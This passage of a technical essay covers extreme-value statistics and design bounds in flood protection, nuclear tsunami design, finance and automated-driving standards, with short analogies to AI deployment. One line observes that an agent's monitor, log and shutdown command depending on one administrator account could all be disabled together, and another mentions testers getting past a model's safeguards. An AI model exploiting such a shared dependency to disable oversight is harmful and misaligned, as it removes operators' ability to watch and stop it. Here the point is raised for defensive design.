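The last figure is higher than the 69 million needed to assess the old version from scratch. That assessment started with 90 percent confidence that the old version met a very strict goal, while the new one starts only with the weaker claim that the new version is probably no worse than its predecessor. An agent developer who replaces the underlying model every few months faces the same problem, and should not carry over the old breach rate just because the new model seems better.

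More recent work links the method to staged deployment, in which a developer starts with a small fleet and expands it as clean experience accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes this as a way to contain risk early on. After $t_0$ clean hours, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer without a prior gives a 91 percent chance of getting through another tenth of $t_0$ without a failure. Increasing total exposure tenfold takes about 24 such steps, and the chance of getting through all of them is only 10 percent. Small steps let the developer stop after the first failure, before the system is running everywhere, but they don't make that failure less likely.

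### Structured expert judgment

When no data exist, designers can ask experts, but averaging their guesses gives careless experts as much influence as careful ones. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's method, analysts first ask each expert questions whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a range that she is 90 percent sure contains the answer. If only four of her ten ranges contain the answer, she is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 tries. Analysts then give more weight to experts whose ranges were both accurate and narrow.

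For an AI service, the test questions could concern the previous model, such as how many hours outside testers needed to first get past its safeguards. The experts would then answer the same question for the new model. The method assumes that experts who do well on the test questions will also do well on the real one. This is least certain for events that have never happened, because analysts have no similar events with known answers to ask about. Experts who learned from the same past incidents also tend to overlook the same new attack, and weighting their answers differently cannot correct an error they all share.

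### Importance sampling

Simulation offers a way to see more rare events. A designer who simulates ordinary traffic will wait a long time for a crash, so she makes dangerous situations more common and then corrects for having done so. This is *importance sampling*. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of a simulated encounter $x$ in ordinary traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the altered traffic. She counts each crash with a weight of $P(x)/q(x)$, so the estimated crash probability from $n$ runs is

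$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{crash in run } i],$$

where the last factor is 1 if run $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the car ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s² in one of every 100,000 encounters, and one in 100 of those encounters ends in a crash. The crash probability is 1 in 10 million, so seeing 100 crashes would take about a billion ordinary runs. If the simulator makes the car ahead brake that hard in half of all runs, 20,000 runs produce about 100 crashes. Each crash is weighted by the real frequency of hard braking divided by its simulated frequency, 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. The estimated crash probability is then 100 × 0.00002/20,000, which is again 1 in 10 million. The same weighting works for answers sampled from a language model.

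Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) build a full driving test on this principle in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. They model ordinary traffic from recorded driving and give each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle. They adjust that chance until the mix of crashes resembles real statistics. At each critical moment, the simulator picks the vehicle most likely to collide with the car under test and makes that vehicle's dangerous maneuvers more frequent.

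The estimate is correct on average, but it can mislead badly if the designer has made the wrong situations more common. Suppose that in the example, cars cutting in also cause crashes, once in every million encounters without hard braking. These crashes are ten times as common as the others, yet the 20,000 runs have only about a 1 percent chance of containing one. The designer would nearly always report 1 in 10 million when the true rate is 11 in 10 million. In the remaining 1 percent of cases, a single cut-in crash with a weight of 2 would raise her estimate to about 1 in 10,000.

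Even a well-chosen simulation depends on the traffic model for $P(x)$. The designer supplied the figure of one hard-braking encounter in 100,000. If the true figure is one in 10,000, her crash estimate is ten times too low, and more runs will not reveal the error. Importance sampling can show how a car responds to rare behavior, but estimating how often that behavior occurs requires observing real people.

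## How designs built on return periods have failed

Events that planners had considered too rare to prepare for hit a river valley in Germany, a stretch of the Venezuelan coast, a Japanese nuclear plant, the city of New Orleans and a group of investment funds. The planners made different mistakes. In New Orleans, part of the flood protection also collapsed before the water reached the level it was built to withstand.

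### The Ahr valley, 2021

In July 2021, heavy rain over western Germany caused a flood on the river Ahr that killed 134 people in the valley. The water destroyed the gauge at the town of Altenahr before the flood peaked, so hydrologists estimated from the marks it left that the flow peaked at 1,000 to 1,200 cubic meters per second.

The state of Rhineland-Palatinate had calculated its official 100-year flow from a continuous record that began only in 1946, so the calculation left out the great floods of 1804 and 1910 (Ludwig, Ehmele and colleagues, 2023, *A multi-disciplinary analysis of the exceptional flood event of July 2021*). Geographers had published estimates of both floods in 2014.

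Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues (2022), in *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser*, measured the effect of leaving out historical floods. They fitted a GEV distribution to the yearly peak flows from 1946 to 2019. Then they added five reconstructed floods from 1804 to 1920 and filled the years in between with smaller floods drawn at random from the modern record. They repeated this 10,000 times, varying the reconstructed flows within their margins of error. For the 2021 flood they assumed a peak of 1,090 m³/s, equal to their estimate for 1804.

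| | Record from 1946 only | With the historical floods |
|---|---|---|
| Shape parameter | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 100-year flow | 227 m³/s | 315 m³/s |
| 1,000-year flow | 322 m³/s | 609 m³/s |
| Return period of the 2021 flood | over 100 million years | about 8,700 years (90 percent interval 2,600 to 58,700) |

The first curve fitted the measured floods very well, so an engineer using only the modern record would have had no reason to reject it. Germany also publishes maps of an "extreme" flood, and on the Ahr the state calculates the extreme flow by multiplying the 100-year flow by 1.26. With the first curve, this gives 286 m³/s, which has a return period of 419 years. The river exceeded that flow in 1804, 1910 and 2021. With the second curve, even the 100-year flow is higher than 286 m³/s. The official extreme flood map for Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler showed little danger to built-up areas, and 69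 of the 134 people who died had lived in the town.

Even a return period of 8,700 years is probably too long. If it were right, the chance of another flood as large as that of 1804 in the 217 years to 2021 would have been only 2.5 percent. Vorogushyn and colleagues note that the floods of 1804 and 1910 both lie outside the 90 percent interval of their own curve, and they suspect that the record mixes two kinds of flood. Most yearly peaks come in winter, but the floods of 1804, 1888, 1910 and 2021 all came in summer. The many ordinary winter floods largely determine the fitted curve, so its tail is closer to that of winter floods alone.

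Leipzig University's *Sediments of the Ahr river show recurring high-magnitude flood events* (2026) reports that drill cores from the floodplain contain deposits from floods in 1804, 1910 and 2021, and from a previously unknown flood near the end of the 5th century. Four such floods in about 1,500 years is roughly one every 400 years. This suggests that very destructive floods are a regular feature of the valley, but it is not a return period for 1,090 m³/s, because the 1910 flood carried only about half as much water as the 1804 flood and still left comparable deposits.

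Past floods cannot show how often floods will happen in the future either, because the climate is changing. Ludwig and colleagues simulated the storm of July 2021 in a climate two degrees warmer. Rainfall rose by 18 percent, and the flood peak at Altenahr rose by 39 percent.

### Vargas, 1999

On 15 December 1999, more than 410 mm of rain fell at Maiquetía airport, on the coast of Vargas state in Venezuela, almost three times the previous daily record. The disaster killed an estimated 30,000 people. The error was in the rainfall estimates, which had given planners no particular cause for concern, and not in any single wall or dam built to a design height.

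Those estimates came from the Gumbel distribution, which is the GEV distribution with a shape parameter of zero. When engineers fitted it to the yearly maxima from before 1999, it implied a return period of about 17 million years for that day's rain (Sisson, Pericchi and Coles, 2005, *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards*).

*Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling* (Coles and Pericchi, 2003) reanalyzed the same history. It estimated the shape parameter instead of fixing it at zero, used daily rainfall instead of only the yearly maxima, gave the wet and dry seasons separate tails, and allowed for uncertainty in the parameters. From data that ended before the disaster, it calculated a chance of about one in three that such a day would occur within 50 years, or about 1 in 120 a year.

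Sisson and colleagues show the separate effects of two of these changes on another record, the volume of Lake Managua in Nicaragua. In 1998 Hurricane Mitch filled the lake to more than twice its previous maximum. The researchers fitted four models to the data from earlier years and used each to calculate Mitch's return period.

| Model | Parameters fixed at their best estimates | Parameter uncertainty included |
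|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, shape fixed at zero | 824,000 years | 343,000 years |
| GEV, shape estimated | 916 years | 311 years |

Estimating the shape from the data instead of assuming a Gumbel curve shortened the return period by a factor of 900, and including uncertainty shortened it by another factor of three. The data only modestly favored the heavier tail. The estimated shape was 0.21 with a standard error of 0.11, and the maximum log-likelihood rose by 2.20, just above the 1.92 usually required. An engineer who kept the Gumbel curve out of habit would have seen little wrong with it.

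Uncertainty matters because a Bayesian analyst averages the exceedance probability over all plausible parameter values, instead of calculating it from the best ones alone. For a level $z$ and past data $H$,

$$P(Z > z \mid H) = \int P(Z > z \mid \mu, \sigma, \xi)\; p(\mu, \sigma, \xi \mid H)\; d\mu\, d\sigma\, d\xi,$$

where $p$ is the posterior distribution of the parameters. Suppose that two curves are equally plausible, and one gives a level a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 while the other gives 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 200. The more pessimistic curve accounts for nearly all of it, so a designer who is unsure of the tail should normally expect more breaches than the best-fitting curve predicts. In *A Fully Probabilistic Approach to Extreme Rainfall Modeling*, the same group of statisticians blames the neglect of such uncertainty for the "embarrassingly frequent" failure of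 statistics to foresee disasters.

The reanalysis also has weaknesses. Its features were chosen after the disaster, when it was known which answer would look right, and the paper acknowledges that critics could dispute its assumption of exactly two seasons. Because it models single days, it also doesn't account for the rain continuing for three days. These objections make the figure of one in three doubtful, but they do not make the figure of 17 million years credible.

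### Fukushima, 2011

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's east coast was designed for a tsunami of 3.122 m. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), a report by the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, traces this figure to a single earthquake in Chile in 1960, whose waves crossed the Pacific and reached that height at a port 50 km from the site. The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), placed its seawater pumps 4 m above the reference sea level and the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 at 10 m.

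TEPCO recalculated the tsunami several times.

| Year | Basis | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 1960 tsunami at a nearby port | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Civil engineers' standard method | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial with a large earthquake in the trench off Fukushima | up to 15.7 m |
| 2009 | Standard method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 m |
| 2011 | Actual tsunami | 13.1 m, flooding up to 15.5 m |

The standard method used only earthquakes in the historical record, which included no great earthquake in the trench directly opposite the plant. A government research body thought one could happen anywhere along the trench, and the 2008 trial calculation followed that view. TEPCO raised the pump motors to suit the lower results from the standard method. It asked the civil engineers to review the higher result from the trial calculation and took no interim measures.

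The lack of recorded tsunami damage at the Fukushima site was weak evidence that the plant was safe. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) quotes a Japanese seismologist who said that nobody had recorded damage there because a high cliff used to stand on the site. TEPCO had cut that cliff from about 30 m down to 10 m, partly to make it easier to pump seawater to the reactors. Past tsunamis could therefore have done no damage at the original cliff and still been high enough to flood the lowered site. Chile and Alaska, also on the Pacific rim, had both had earthquakes of magnitude 9 or more in the 1960s. According to the IAEA, international practice already called for using such comparisons when local data were missing.

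In 1968 a committee planning the Onagawa plant, 120 km to the north, also estimated a tsunami of about 3 m. But its members knew there had been larger tsunamis in 869 and 1611, whose heights at the site were unknown, so they set the ground level at 14.8 m. In 2011 the tsunami reached about 13 m there too. Some water entered a basement through a pump conduit, but the plant kept enough power to cool its reactors. Both companies' first estimates were about 10 m too low, and Onagawa survived because the committee had set the ground level far above its estimate.

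### Abrupt loss of protection

The tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 emergency diesel generators at Fukushima Daiichi, many of which stood in basements. It also flooded the pumps that supplied the generators with cooling water. The outside power lines were also down, so Units 1 to 5 lost all mains and generator power. The surviving generator stood on higher ground, and workers managed to connect it to Units 5 and 6. Units 1 to 3, which had been running, overheated and suffered core damage within days.

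Nuclear engineers call this a cliff edge effect, which the IAEA's *Design Considerations for Nuclear Power Plants Against Tsunamis* (2025) defines as an abrupt change in a plant's condition after a small change in some input. The tsunami exceeded the design height by 10 m, which is not a small change, but only the last few meters of it ruined the plant. If the water had stayed below 10 m, it would have reached the pumps but not the main buildings. It rose a few meters above the buildings' ground level and reached generators, switchgear and some of the batteries together.

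The earthquake did much less damage than the flooding. Shaking at three of the reactors exceeded the revised design values, by as much as a quarter at Unit 2, but according to the IAEA it did no serious damage to safety equipment. Designers had given the structures large margins against shaking, and a frame that carries somewhat more than its design load usually bends before it breaks, whereas an electrical cabinet stops working when it is under water.

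This difference affects how much protection a given return period buys. At Hook of Holland, in van Dantzig's formula from earlier, sea levels that exceed a dike do so by 33 cm on average. If a dike collapses whenever water tops it, every exceedance causes the full loss. Suppose instead that the dike leaks gradually, so that the loss rises evenly from nothing at the crest to the full amount one meter above it. For an exponential tail with average excess $s$ and a damage range of width $w$, the average loss is a fraction

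$$\frac{s}{w}\left(1 - e^{-w/s}\right)$$

of the full amount, here about 31 percent. The return period is the same for both dikes, but the second does less than a third of the harm. Heavy tails weaken this benefit. If the exceedance probability fell with the fourth power of the height, as in the earlier comparison, the average excess above a 5.3 m dike would be 1.8 m, and the gradual dike would still suffer 71 percent of the full loss.

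Designers of an AI envelope can look for the same kind of weakness, where one failure disables several safeguards at once. If an agent's monitor, activity log and shutdown command all depend on one administrator account, anyone who gets into that account can disable all three, so it is a mistake to count them as separate safeguards.

### New Orleans, 2005

After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, Congress authorized the Army Corps of Engineers to protect the city from the "Standard Project Hurricane", the most severe combination of weather conditions that experts considered reasonably characteristic of the region. Like the UK's reasonable worst case, this scenario was chosen first and assigned a probability later, a return period of roughly 200 to 300 years. The weather service later revised the storm's winds upward, but the Corps largely kept building to the older figures.

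When Hurricane Katrina arrived on 29 August 2005, its surge rose above the levees east of New Orleans. Some flooding there was unavoidable once the water exceeded the design level, but hours of overflow also washed open gaps in levees made of sandy fill.

The walls along the city's drainage canals failed differently. A long section of the wall on the 17th Street Canal gave way while the water was still well below its top. The wall stood on steel sheets driven into soft ground. As the water rose, it pushed the wall outward and opened a gap between the sheets and the soil on the canal side. Water filled the gap and pressed on the sheets far below the canal bed, until the wall and the soil behind it slid away on a layer of weak clay. The designers had not allowed for the gap and had overestimated the strength of the clay.

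The Corps' own investigation found 50 major breaches and attributed four of them to foundations that failed before water rose over the wall. It also found that some structures stood more than half a meter below their intended height, because the ground had sunk and surveyors had measured from outdated reference points.

A more severe design storm would have helped in the east, but it would not by itself have corrected the canal walls' foundations. Suppose that a system has a 250-year design level, and that its walls also have a 1 percent chance each year of breaking below it. The yearly chance of a flood is then about 1.4 percent. Raising the design level to 1,000 years, with the same weakness in the foundations, lowers that only to 1.1 percent. (Both probabilities are invented.)

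### The markets in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several investment funds that chose shares by computer lost large sums. One run by Goldman Sachs lost about 30 percent of its value in a week. Goldman's finance chief, David Viniar, told the Financial Times that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

Funds like these used the standard deviation of past returns to decide how much they could safely borrow, so that standard deviation served as their design basis. Under a normal distribution, a daily loss of 25 standard deviations has a return period of about $10^{135}$ years. The losses Viniar described therefore rule out the normal model, and his figure is little guide to how unlucky the funds were.

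A distribution with heavier tails than the normal can explain one daily loss of 25 standard deviations, but not several in a row. If daily losses followed a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, in which the chance of exceeding a large loss falls with the fourth power of its size, a 25-sigma loss would occur about once in 2,000 years. Three in a row would occur less than once in 500 trillion years if the days were independent.

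The funds' losses were not independent, because many funds owned and had bet against the same shares. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo tested this by simulating a simple strategy of buying recent losers and selling recent winners. Without any borrowed money, it lost nearly 7 percent from 7 to 9 August 2007 and regained most of that on the 10th. The overall stock market rose on the first two of those days. Khandani and Lo concluded that at least one large fund had probably sold its holdings in a hurry, which pushed prices against every fund with similar positions and forced some of those to sell as well. They inferred the sale from prices and did not identify the seller, but the quick recovery fits forced selling better than bad news about the companies.

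Crowding of this kind can turn a small shock into a large one. Suppose that each fund forced to sell drives, on average, $m$ others to do the same. If $m$ is below 1, one initial sale leads to an average of

$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

sales in total. With $m = 0.5$ the total is 2, and with $m = 0.9$ it is 10. As more funds copy a successful strategy, $m$ rises, and at 1 or above the selling can continue until it runs out of sellers. In calm years, none of this shows up in the standard deviation of returns. The funds' own precautions made it worse, since a rule to sell after a given loss protects one fund but harms the others when many have the same rule.

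### Six kinds of error

| Error | Where it occurred | A check that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Short record | Ahr: 74 years of measurements. Fukushima: a few centuries of local history | Compare the length of the record with the return period, and search for older or distant evidence |
| Wrong tail | Vargas: Gumbel curve. August 2007: normal curve | Estimate the shape and include its uncertainty |
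| Mixed causes | Ahr: winter and summer floods. Vargas: wet and dry seasons | Fit each cause separately |
| Change over time | New Orleans: sinking ground. August 2007: growing crowds in the same shares | Repeat the estimate on a fixed schedule |
| Dependence | Fukushima: generators flooded together. August 2007: funds selling together | Ask which single event could defeat several safeguards |
| Disregarded evidence | Ahr: floods of 1804 and 1910. Fukushima: the 2008 trial. New Orleans: the revised storm | Decide in advance who must act on a higher estimate, and how soon |

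The broken canal walls in New Orleans have no row in the table, because they failed inside the bound.

The errors often occurred together. On the Ahr, the short record contained hardly any large summer floods, so neither the mixture of causes nor the heavy tail was visible in it. Better curve fitting would have helped most in Vargas. At Fukushima, TEPCO's own staff had calculated a flood level close to the real one three years before the disaster, and better statistics would have helped only if the company had acted on them. Higher estimates are expensive to act on and often look speculative at first, which makes it easy to order another study instead.

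The table cannot show how common these errors are. All five cases became famous because they went badly, and nobody writes inquiries into the many dikes and plants that had equally poor grounds for their design levels but faced no extreme event. Onagawa is a rare exception, and people know about it mainly because Fukushima failed.

### When a surpassed level proves a code wrong

Events are expected to exceed design levels occasionally. The Standard Project Hurricane had a return period of 200 to 300 years, which means a 12 to 18 percent chance of being exceeded within 40 years, so Katrina's surge did not by itself show that the figure was wrong. This reasoning does not account for the four failed foundations, because a wall should hold against any water below its design level.

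The defense is weaker when the stated probability is extremely small. Critics hear about the one site where disaster struck, so they have to count all the sites where it could have. If $N$ sites each have a level with a return period of $T$ years, then over $L$ years

$$P(\text{at least one site exceeds its level}) \le \frac{NL}{T}.$$

Suppose that engineers had fitted curves to 10,000 rivers and watched them all for a century. If the curves were right, the chance that any of the rivers would have a flood with a return period of 100 million years would be at most 1 percent, even if one storm could hit many of them. The single flood of 2021 was therefore enough to discredit the curve fitted to the Ahr's modern record. The same argument discredits the return periods of 17 million years for Vargas and $10^{135}$ years for Goldman Sachs.

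The argument is less decisive for Fukushima. A 2006 trial calculation by TEPCO put the yearly probability of a tsunami above 10 m between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, although the company did not treat the result as a real frequency. With about 200 nuclear sites worldwide and 40 years of operation each, the upper bound on the chance of at least one event this rare is between 0.8 and 8 percent. That should make an engineer suspicious of the calculation, but it is not enough evidence to reject it.

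To test ordinary return periods, engineers would need to fix the levels in advance and then count exceedances over many sites. For example, 400 river gauges with 100-year levels should record about 40 exceedances in 10 years. If they recorded 60, and the gauges were independent, the excess would be 3.2 standard deviations, which is strong evidence that the levels are too low. If each large storm pushed five gauges over their levels at once, the same excess would be only 1.4 standard deviations and could easily be chance. The engineers should also compare the size of the exceedances with the fitted tail, since a design code can predict the right number of exceedances and still badly underestimate their size.

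A code that passes may still contain bad levels for individual sites. If the levels are too high on half the rivers and too low on the rest, the total count can be about right. Engineers should therefore also count separately for groups they have reason to doubt, such as rivers with short records.

### What changed afterward

Japan made the most far-reaching changes. Before the Fukushima accident, its nuclear regulator had no power to change the design basis of an existing plant. New rules in 2013 introduced backfitting, which makes existing plants meet new requirements. According to the IAEA, the design tsunami now has to exceed any that historical records or sediment deposits indicate, and plants need several layers of protection, such as a sea wall backed by watertight doors. Operators also have to prepare for accidents beyond the design basis. In its own guide, the IAEA now asks designers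 to look for cliff edges both at the design level and beyond it. After the accident, it also recommended prompt interim measures whenever a new estimate exceeds the old one, which TEPCO had not taken.

In New Orleans, the Corps replaced the single design storm with a surge level calculated from many simulated hurricanes. The new system, which cost about $14.5 billion, protects against a surge with a return period of 100 years, while the old system's nominal standard was 250 years. The new system can still be safer than the old one, which collapsed, because the Corps built barriers that keep surges out of the canals and strengthened levees so that a larger surge could flow over them without breaking them.

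German practice has changed more slowly. Vorogushyn and colleagues found that some states based their "extreme" flood maps on a flow with a return period of 200 years, while Baden-Württemberg used about 1,000. They proposed using about 1,000 years nationwide and showing the largest reliably documented flood on the same map. They also welcomed plans to revise the national guideline so that engineers would analyze different types of flood separately and check whether the flood record is stationary.

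In response to the wider financial crisis that followed August 2007, international rules from 2009 required banks to calculate possible losses using data from a period of severe market stress as well as recent data. Later rules replaced the main measure, a quantile of daily losses, with the average loss beyond a quantile. Under the old measure, two banks could report the same risk even if one of them would lose ten times as much on its worst days.

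## Setting bounds on ordinary human behavior

The designers of an automated car need dozens of bounds on human behavior, because the people around it can brake, swerve, speed up, step off the curb or react late. A flood engineer usually needs a bound on only one quantity, such as the flow of a river. Data on everyday behavior is plentiful, since any busy road provides thousands of examples a day. But behavior varies with age, place and situation, and people, unlike rivers, adapt once they learn how the car responds.

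### What the driving standards require

A United Nations regulation approved in 2021 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without a human driving. These systems must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", but the regulation sets no threshold for how rare an event must be to count as unforeseeable.

The engineering association IEEE took up that question in IEEE 2846, the standard that drew on RSS. An overview of the final draft defines behavior as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence" (IEEE, 2022). Whether a rate is measurable depends on how long someone has been measuring. A 60-hour study would probably miss an event that happens once in 10,000 hours, but a fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would encounter it about once a day.

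The standard describes common driving situations and lists the quantities that need a bound in each. The table gives some examples.

| Situation | What designers have to bound |
|---|---|
| Driving behind someone | Hardest braking |
| Being followed | Hardest acceleration, least braking, longest response time |
| Driving next to someone | Greatest sideways speed and acceleration, longest response time |
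| Someone crossing on foot | Highest speed, fastest turn, longest response time |
| Oncoming traffic | Hardest acceleration, least braking, greatest drift within the lane |

The standard gives the bounds as symbols without values. When the draft was finished, the working group knew of only two relevant numbers in regulations. A German rule lets an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². The UN regulation treats braking above 5 m/s² by the automated car itself as an emergency maneuver, which limits other people's behavior only indirectly.

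A 2025 amendment to IEEE 2846 added lane changes and more types of road user. A companion recommended practice, IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2025), describes how to choose values for the bounds in a given context, update them as a situation unfolds, and validate them by checking the output of the safety model that uses them. According to IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, IEEE 2846 does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and neither document guarantees that the whole system is safe. The developer still has to choose the data, the tolerable breach rate and the values themselves.

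### Measured speed, braking and reaction time

To help developers, the working group also compiled IEEE's *Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* (2022). The overview lists some of the walking and running speeds the review found, in m/s. Its laboratory rows combine two studies.

| Setting | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk without signals | 1.5 | |
| Another crosswalk | 1.93 | |
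| Jaywalking at an intersection | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Walking in a laboratory | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Jogging in a laboratory | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Running jaywalker | | 12.4 |

The last figure is about the sprinter Usain Bolt's top speed, so it is closer to a physical limit than to the speed of any pedestrian a driver will meet. A car that assumed pedestrians could move this fast would have to allow for a person 10 m from the road arriving in front of it 0.8 seconds later, and could hardly drive past a busy sidewalk. At 1.5 m/s, the same person would take 6.7 seconds.

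For braking, *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) replaces the word "foreseeable" with a rate per hour. Twenty experienced drivers each drove a 50 km route six times in a car with radar and a camera. In 63 hours, the sensors recorded 1,300 occasions when the vehicle ahead slowed down, or 20.6 an hour. The researchers then estimated the average deceleration that the vehicle ahead would exceed at a chosen rate, first by smoothing the whole distribution and separately by fitting a generalized Pareto curve to the hardest tenth of the decelerations.

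| Tolerated rate | Smoothed distribution | Generalized Pareto curve |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 hours | 3.01 m/s² | 2.34 m/s² |
| Once in 100 hours | 5.41 m/s² | 3.36 m/s² |

The methods are not exactly comparable, because the smoothed version bounds speed and braking together, but the difference is large. For the two cars at 30 m/s in the first worked example, a bound of 5.41 m/s² gives a required gap of 52 m, while 3.36 m/s² gives 1.4 m. A gap of 1.4 m is unsafe on a motorway, and a bound that the car ahead breaches every 100 hours is far too weak.

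The earlier calculation from a target for fatal accidents allowed one breach in two million hours. Extending the fitted curve to that rate gives a bound of about 9.5 m/s², which looks sensible, but the curve was fitted to only 130 decelerations. The estimated shape parameter is 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.09. Changing it by two standard errors in either direction, with the scale unchanged, gives bounds from 3.5 to 55 m/s². Most of that range can be ruled out from the limits of tire grip, but not from the data alone.

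The highest value in a recording may be an unreliable bound. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, used such values when they applied IEEE 2846 to just under three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen. The hardest braking by a vehicle ahead was 2.01 m/s² in 328 cases. They had three cases of pedestrians walking ahead of a car, and they warn that the resulting bound may not be representative. The fastest pedestrian crossing the road moved at 8.24 m/s, almost 30 km/h, which could be a sprint or a tracking error.

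A bound set from campus data can transfer badly to motorways. In German motorway data, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, found 20,351 decelerations by a vehicle ahead, of which 482 exceeded the campus bound of 2 m/s², or about one in every 42.

Reaction times vary just as much. In 2023, de Gelder and Op den Camp assumed a log-normal distribution, which has a longer tail on the slow side, with a mean of 0.92 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.28. Under that distribution, one driver in 100 takes longer than 1.76 seconds, and one in a million takes longer than 3.6. The one-in-a-million figure is not credible for real traffic, because the distribution describes drivers who are watching the road, and anyone reading a text message can take longer than that.

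Two driver models based on the UN regulation react after 0.35 and 0.6 seconds. If the log-normal curve is right, only about one driver in 1,000 is as quick as the faster model, and about one in ten is as quick as the slower. The comparison is approximate because studies start timing at different moments. A short reaction time sets a demanding standard when a regulator asks whether the automated car should have avoided a collision, but it would be unsafe to assume that the driver behind will react that quickly when the automated car brakes. Designers who take a number from a regulation therefore need to check whether it errs on the safe side in their own use.

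### Estimating crashes from near misses

Traffic researchers estimate crash rates from near misses by fitting an extreme value model and extrapolating it to collisions. A common measure is time to collision, the time left before two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The researcher reverses the sign of these times, so that the most dangerous encounters have the largest values, and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the values above a threshold. A crash corresponds to a time to collision of zero or less.

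Suppose that a near miss, or "conflict", is any encounter in which the time to collision drops below $t$ seconds. The fitted chance that a conflict ends in a crash is

$$P(\text{crash} \mid \text{conflict}) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi\, t}{\sigma_u}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

or zero if the bracket is not positive. Take a threshold of 1.5 seconds, a scale of 0.25 seconds and an intersection with 10,000 conflicts a year. All of these inputs are invented.

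| Shape parameter | Chance that a conflict ends in a crash | Crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 in 400 | 25 |

With 150 conflicts, the standard error of the shape would be about 0.08, so all three rows could easily fit the same video. The curve in the first row ends at 0.25 seconds and gives a crash zero probability.

The method therefore needs checking against real crashes. Yue, Guo and colleagues (2025) did so in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation*, using conflicts from three signalized intersections in Surrey, British Columbia. Their model describes ordinary conflicts with one distribution and extreme ones with a generalized Pareto tail, and estimates the threshold between them jointly with its other parameters. Besides the varying threshold described earlier, the model has a scale that changes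 with traffic conditions and separate random effects for each intersection. Of five versions with different distributions for ordinary conflicts, the log-normal version fit best and gave the most accurate crash estimates. The model's thresholds also gave better crash estimates than thresholds picked from plots or by a related statistical method.

This is encouraging, but three intersections are few, and a model that outperforms others on one crash record must still be shown to predict crashes elsewhere. In an early and often-cited test published in 2006, the traffic engineers Praprut Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko estimated right-angle crashes at 12 intersections from a few hours of video at each. At seven of the 12, the estimate fell within the statistical margin around the recorded number of crashes. That margin is wide, running from about one to ten for a site with four recorded crashes.

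Other studies judge a model by how well it fits the near misses themselves. In *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, Anis, Li and colleagues (2024) used recordings by Waymo cars from six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. They fitted a GEV distribution to the most dangerous moment from each 20-second encounter, with parameters that depended on speed, acceleration and braking. Allowing for differences between places and drivers improved a standard score of model fit by 6 to 11 percent. The score measures how well the model describes near misses, but not whether it predicts the right number of crashes.

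The earlier objection, that near misses and crashes may have different causes, applies to all of these models. About three in ten US road deaths involve a drunk driver, but a daytime video of an intersection shows few drunk drivers. Yue and colleagues inadvertently give the objection some support by letting their curve jump at the threshold, partly because ordinary and extreme conflicts may have "distinct mechanisms". If the mechanism can change between mild and severe conflicts, it can also change between severe conflicts and crashes.

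Near-miss models can still help compare two intersections, or the same intersection before and after a redesign, if the mix of causes stays similar. They are weaker evidence for an absolute breach rate. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed a broader range of methods for reducing road testing. They found that all of them had substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

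### A walking speed and a pilot's reaction time

Engineers in other fields often use a single number for human behavior. ISO 13855, an international standard for machine safety, sets how far a light curtain or similar safeguard must be from a dangerous machine. The curtain detects a person and triggers a stop, which must finish before the person reaches the machine. The standard assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. If a machine takes 0.5 seconds to stop, the curtain must be at least 0.8 m away, plus an allowance for how far someone can reach through before the curtain detects them. For a coarse curtain that allowance is 0.85 m, so the total is 1.65 m.

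A walking speed of 1.6 m/s would be a poor choice of maximum. In one of the laboratory studies in the IEEE review, people walked at 1.5 m/s on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If their speeds were normally distributed, about 31 percent walked faster than 1.6 m/s. But someone walking at 1.93 m/s covers only 0.97 m in half a second, so the allowance for reach protects anyone who is not also stretching out an arm. A person jogging at 4 m/s covers 2 m in that time and reaches the machine while it is still moving. The standard explicitly excludes running, jumping and falling, and it applies only to people aged 14 and over. A factory can enforce those limits with training, floor markings and locked doors, but no one can enforce them on a city street.

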